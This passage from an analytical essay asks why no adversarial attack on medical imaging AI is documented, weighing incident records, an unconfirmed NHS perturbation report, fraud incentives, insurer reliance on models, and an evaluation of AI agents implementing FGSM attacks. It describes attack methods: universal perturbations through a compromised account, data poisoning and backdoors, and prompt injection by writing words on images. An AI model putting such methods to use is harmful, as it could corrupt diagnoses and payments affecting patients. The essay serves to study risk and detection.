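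Two other sources offer weak evidence that no such attack has been documented. Abtahi and colleagues built eight attack scenarios for healthcare AI from 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, and they call these scenarios projections, "not documented incidents". They would presumably have used a real attack if they had known of one. Dell's *guarding against adversarial machine learning* states that there were no documented attacks on medical imaging, but it is a vendor's page and at least two years old.

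Counting entries in incident databases can also mislead. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, and hazards, where it might. The closest entry that turned up, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), covers the experiment in which 17 radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from synthetic ones. According to the monitor's AI-generated explanation, the study is an incident because fake images had deceived professionals. Those professionals were volunteers in a test, and no patient's care depended on their answers. By contrast, the monitor classes a radiology report on the security of language models as a hazard (OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted*, 2025).

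An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it and then reports it. International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) gives an idea of how much can drop out at the second step. NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals in England, investigated 2,914 patient data breaches from 2021 onwards and referred 409 of them, or 14%, to the data protection regulator. (Trusts have to refer only breaches that could put patients' rights at risk, so they weren't necessarily hiding the rest.)

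Suppose hospitals notice one attack on an imaging model in ten, and 14% of those become public. Each attack then has a 1.4% chance of entering the record. If there have been $N$ attacks, the chance that the record is still empty is

$$(1 - 0.014)^N$$

The chance of an empty record is 49% if there were 50 attacks and 6% if there were 200. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but with rates like these, an empty record would be good evidence against hundreds of attacks but almost no evidence against a few dozen.

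### An unconfirmed report from an NHS trust

*Incident Report*, published on the website AI Security Wire, claims that a real attack took place at an unnamed trust in the East of England. The trust supposedly confirmed in May 2026 that someone had manipulated 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks. According to this account, the attacker used a compromised service account to reach the software that carries images from the PACS to the AI platform, then added the same universal perturbation to every affected image to make the model miss disease. The perturbation changed no pixel by more than 4/255. The vendor reportedly noticed an odd pattern in the model's confidence scores, and the trust took the system offline and told three authorities.

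The story is technically plausible, but it names neither the trust nor the vendor, and web and news searches found no confirmation from the NHS, a regulator or the press. Another AI Security Wire *Incident Report*, about a break-in at a wealth management firm, first states that the firm authorized publication and then describes itself as a "synthetic composite" of several incidents. The hospital report carries no such note, but because the site publishes invented cases in the same format, the report is not reliable without outside confirmation.

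It's also odd that the vendor noticed scores drifting from the extremes towards the middle, because the perturbation was supposedly designed to produce confident negative answers. A perturbation that only partly worked could cause this drift, but the report doesn't explain it.

Even if the report were entirely accurate, it would not describe an attack for gain. It gives no motive, and nobody obviously makes money when a model misses pneumonia. It also states that a radiologist reviewed every case the system flagged and that the trust's protocol required review of all cases, which would have limited the harm.

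### Motive and access, but no attack on a model

Fraud and breach records show that parts of the assumed threat model are realistic. A Florida dermatologist went to prison for performing unnecessary operations, which is good evidence of motive, but his payments did not depend on an image model.

Insiders sometimes try to profit from medical records too. *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a hospital insider who tried to sell a royal's medical records and received only a caution. This person had access and wanted money, but the records were valuable as they were, so selling them required no change to a scan or diagnosis.

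Staff commonly look at patient records improperly. For *NHS records more than 3,000 incidents of staff snooping in patient records*, LBC sent requests to 143 hospital and ambulance trusts, and the 79 that gave exact figures recorded 3,029 incidents over five years. The true total is higher because other trusts would only say "fewer than five" for a given year. In Nottingham, 11 employees lost their jobs after opening the records of three people killed in a knife attack. The cases LBC describes involve staff reading records, not changing images or training data.

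The same distinction applies to outsiders. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, which anyone could open without hacking tools. An attacker could train a surrogate model on such images. But someone who can copy an image from a server can't necessarily replace it there, let alone before a model reads it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in February 2026 that a hacking incident at Triad Radiology in mid-2025 had affected more than 11,000 patients. This also shows access to an imaging provider's data, but nothing about its models.

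Would someone with deeper access bother with a model? In 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for the NHS. As Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* recounts, hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and procedures, and the gang later published over 400 gigabytes of stolen data. The Record reports that one trust, South London and Maudsley, had logged 122 patient safety incidents by January 2026 that involved incorrect, unavailable or delayed test results. Lewisham and Greenwich counted more than 11,000 cancelled appointments, while Guy's and St Thomas' recorded no harm. (The trusts recorded the effects differently, so their figures aren't comparable.)

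Some of those patients got wrong results, but as a side effect of the disruption, which forced staff to use workarounds that risked copying errors and mixed-up patients. Synnovis handles blood and tissue tests, not scans, so the case is better evidence about criminals' methods than about imaging. It suggests that a group able to break into a hospital supplier can put pressure on it by locking systems and stealing data, without working out how any model classifies its inputs.

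### Do payers decide from image models yet?

All this leaves out one condition, that insurers or regulators use image models for approvals. In 2019, Finlayson could find none that did. Later, Bortsova and colleagues still described attacks on insurance and drug-approval decisions as something that could happen "in the future".

Hospitals have adopted image models since then, so there are plenty of deployed systems to attack. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* examines how 66 NHS trusts bought and introduced chest-imaging AI under a funding programme that NHS England launched in 2023.

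But a clinic can use a model without basing payments on its output. In the LungIMPACT trial, which ran in five NHS trusts, the software flagged abnormal chest X-rays so that a radiologist could read them sooner. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. An attacker who made a healthy X-ray look abnormal to such a system would get it read sooner, but the radiologist would then see a healthy chest. The Singapore polyclinic's model also mainly affects who looks at the image and when.

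Dental insurance is the most obvious place to look for payment decisions. Dentists often send X-rays with their claims, and software companies sell insurers tools that review the X-rays automatically. This comes much closer to Finlayson's condition than anything he found in 2019. It meets the condition if the software can approve a claim by itself, because a dishonest dentist then has a reason to fool it. A perturbation achieves little if a dentist at the insurer looks at every image before payment.

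A promise that "a human makes the final decision" may not settle this, because insurers can apply it only to denials. Suppose the software approves 80 of 100 claims automatically and sends the other 20 to a dentist, who decides whether to refuse them. The rule protects patients well, because software alone never refuses a claim, but it doesn't stop a clinic from using a perturbed X-ray to get a claim approved automatically.

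The same question applies to prior authorization, in which a provider needs the insurer's approval before treatment. AI that reads the request form or the doctor's notes isn't an image model, however much it influences the decision. An attack on an image would benefit the attacker only if software also read the scan and its output could get the treatment approved without a doctor's review.

In drug trials, a specialist may have the final say and confirm each measurement that a model makes. A company would then have to deceive the specialist too, which would require a tampered scan instead of a perturbation. If the model's measurements go straight into the statistical analysis, altering the scan files could change the trial's result. None of the attack studies discussed so far counted how many payments or trial results depend on model readings that nobody checks against the image.

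MITRE, a non-profit organization that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. One ATLAS case study, from outside medicine, describes an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used, with losses of over $77 million. People will evidently attack a model that reads images when enough money depends on it. This supports Finlayson's reasoning about incentives and makes the absence of a known medical case more interesting.

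### Why might the record be empty?

Perhaps few payments depend on an image model. This would remove the financial motive, and it fits both Finlayson's failure in 2019 to find a payer that relied on one and the tax authority's losses. If this explanation is right, attacks should start to appear after insurers let software approve claims from images, and at those insurers first. One test would be to compare two insurers that cover the same clinics, only one of which has introduced automatic approval. A sudden rise in approvals at that insurer, from a few clinics whose patients had not changed, would deserve investigation. If years of automatic approval produced no such pattern, even under careful audits, the explanation would be much weaker.

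Even where payers do rely on models, there may be no recorded attacks because easier kinds of fraud are available. Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that some providers were already investing heavily in software to optimize their billing. A clinic that can raise its income with a different code does not need to alter the X-ray. This explanation would gain support if an insurer that uses an image model caught clinics sending in other patients' images, or the same image twice, but never a perturbed one. The evidence would be even stronger if the insurer then made such swaps harder and edited files began to appear, because that would show fraudsters moving on only when the easy method failed.

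Review by doctors is another possible reason, and it limits what a perturbation can achieve in hospitals such as those in the LungIMPACT trial. But it doesn't stop people from trying. If review were the main reason, we would expect some failed attempts. For example, a radiologist might see a healthy chest while the model reports a collapsed lung with high confidence, and an investigation might then find that someone had altered the model's copy of the image. Hospitals could look for such attempts by logging strong disagreements between radiologist and model and comparing their copies of the image in each case. Finding several altered files, none of which had led to a wrong treatment, would favour this explanation.

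Attacks may be happening without anyone noticing. In the FAQ, Finlayson wrote that senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers investing heavily in machine learning generally didn't know adversarial examples existed. People who don't know about an attack are unlikely to check for it. They would more likely blame a wrong answer on a problem such as dataset shift, where new patients or scanners differ from those in the training data, which Finlayson considered a much bigger problem than adversarial attacks.

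Poisoning would be even harder to notice. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored system would run for 6 to 24 months before an unexpected difference in patients' outcomes, a chance cluster of errors or an insider's confession revealed it. They add that hospitals might find the pattern by comparing records across many patients, but privacy law makes them reluctant to do so. These are expert judgements, because there are no real cases in which to measure the delay. Investigations can also be slow. Synnovis took nearly 18 months to complete its forensic investigation of an attack that had been obvious at once.

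Hospitals could test this explanation directly for evasion. The *Science* article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues proposed storing a hash of each image at capture, as AuntMinnie's *Are AI algorithms vulnerable to manipulation by users?* reported, and comparing it later with the file that the model received. If investigators check $n$ randomly chosen images and find no unexplained change, they can be about 95% confident that the share of altered images is below

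$$\frac{3}{n}$$

An audit that found no perturbations in 3,000 images would put the share of perturbed images below one in 1,000. With 300,000 images, the limit would be one in 100,000. If the audit found unexplained changes that turned out to be perturbations, it would show that attacks had gone unnoticed. It would miss the same attacks as signing images at capture, so it could not rule out every attack.

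The simplest of these explanations is that few, if any, payments depend on a model's output, and it fits naturally with the explanation that fraudsters have cheaper methods. Neither requires anyone to have tried an attack and failed. But the evidence for both comes mostly from practices in 2019 and from other kinds of crime, and nobody appears to have published an audit that could show whether attacks are absent or undetected.

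### Do AI agents lower the skill an attacker needs?

Fraudsters may also lack the skill to compute a perturbation. If so, AI agents that write and run code could do it for them. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, by Michael Eniolade, tested a related ability from the defender's side, to find out whether an agent could carry out a security audit for a hospital that has no specialist of its own.

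Each agent received a trained model, a set of patient data and a written specification, and could run commands in an isolated environment. It had to write code for four tests and combine the results into a score. One test was an FGSM attack. Another moved each case step by step towards a case of the opposite class until the model's prediction changed. The other two measured whether the model revealed whose data it was trained on and whether its probabilities matched actual outcomes. In June 2026, each agent attempted each of the task's six versions three times.

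| Agent | Fully correct runs | Average number of commands | Cost of all 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o's failures were mostly clerical. In five runs it stopped before writing the results file, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it apparently had the right components but added them incorrectly. Claude took about 25 minutes to complete all six versions of the task, while Eniolade estimates that a manual audit takes weeks.

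On the breast cancer data, the reference version of the FGSM attack lowered the undefended model's AUROC from above 0.99 to almost zero. But none of the models read images. The breast cancer data consisted of 30 measurements per sample that someone had already computed from microscope pictures, and which might describe features such as the size and shape of cells. The other data set had eight values per patient, including heart rate, temperature and age, which the models used to predict death in intensive care. All were simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, and Eniolade notes that the task would need changes before it could test the deep networks that radiology and pathology use.

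The specification also gave the agents step-by-step pseudocode (a plain-language outline of the program) for every attack, so they showed that they could implement a known method, but not that they could choose one or find a weakness. Some successes are also hard to interpret. The FGSM attack had no effect on the best-defended models, and Eniolade couldn't tell whether the defence worked or the surrogate model gave the attack a useless direction.

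The study is modest evidence that programming is no longer much of an obstacle. Two of the three agents were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do at least as well. But FGSM fits on one line and has long been available in public software libraries, so programming was never the hardest part. The agents started with the model and the data. A real attacker would still need a way to alter the image, either the model's weights or a good enough surrogate, and someone who acts on the model's output.

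Attacking vision-language models already took little skill, even without help from agents. Güler and colleagues needed only to write one word on a photograph. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the radiologist Akinci D'Antonoli likewise contrasts prompt injection with older attacks that took advanced programming skills. If lack of skill were the main thing holding fraudsters back, insurers that let such models judge claims should see inserted words well before they see perturbations.

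A stricter test would give agents only a deployed X-ray model's outputs and a folder of public images, with no pseudocode, and measure how often they produced a working perturbation. If agents succeeded, the preparation cost in the break-even formula would fall. For example, if programming made up half of the invented clinic's $20,000 and an agent did it for almost nothing, the clinic would recover its costs at the 56th image instead of the 112th. If the payer uses no image model, however, there are no denials for the attack to overturn, so the clinic would gain nothing even if the perturbation were free.
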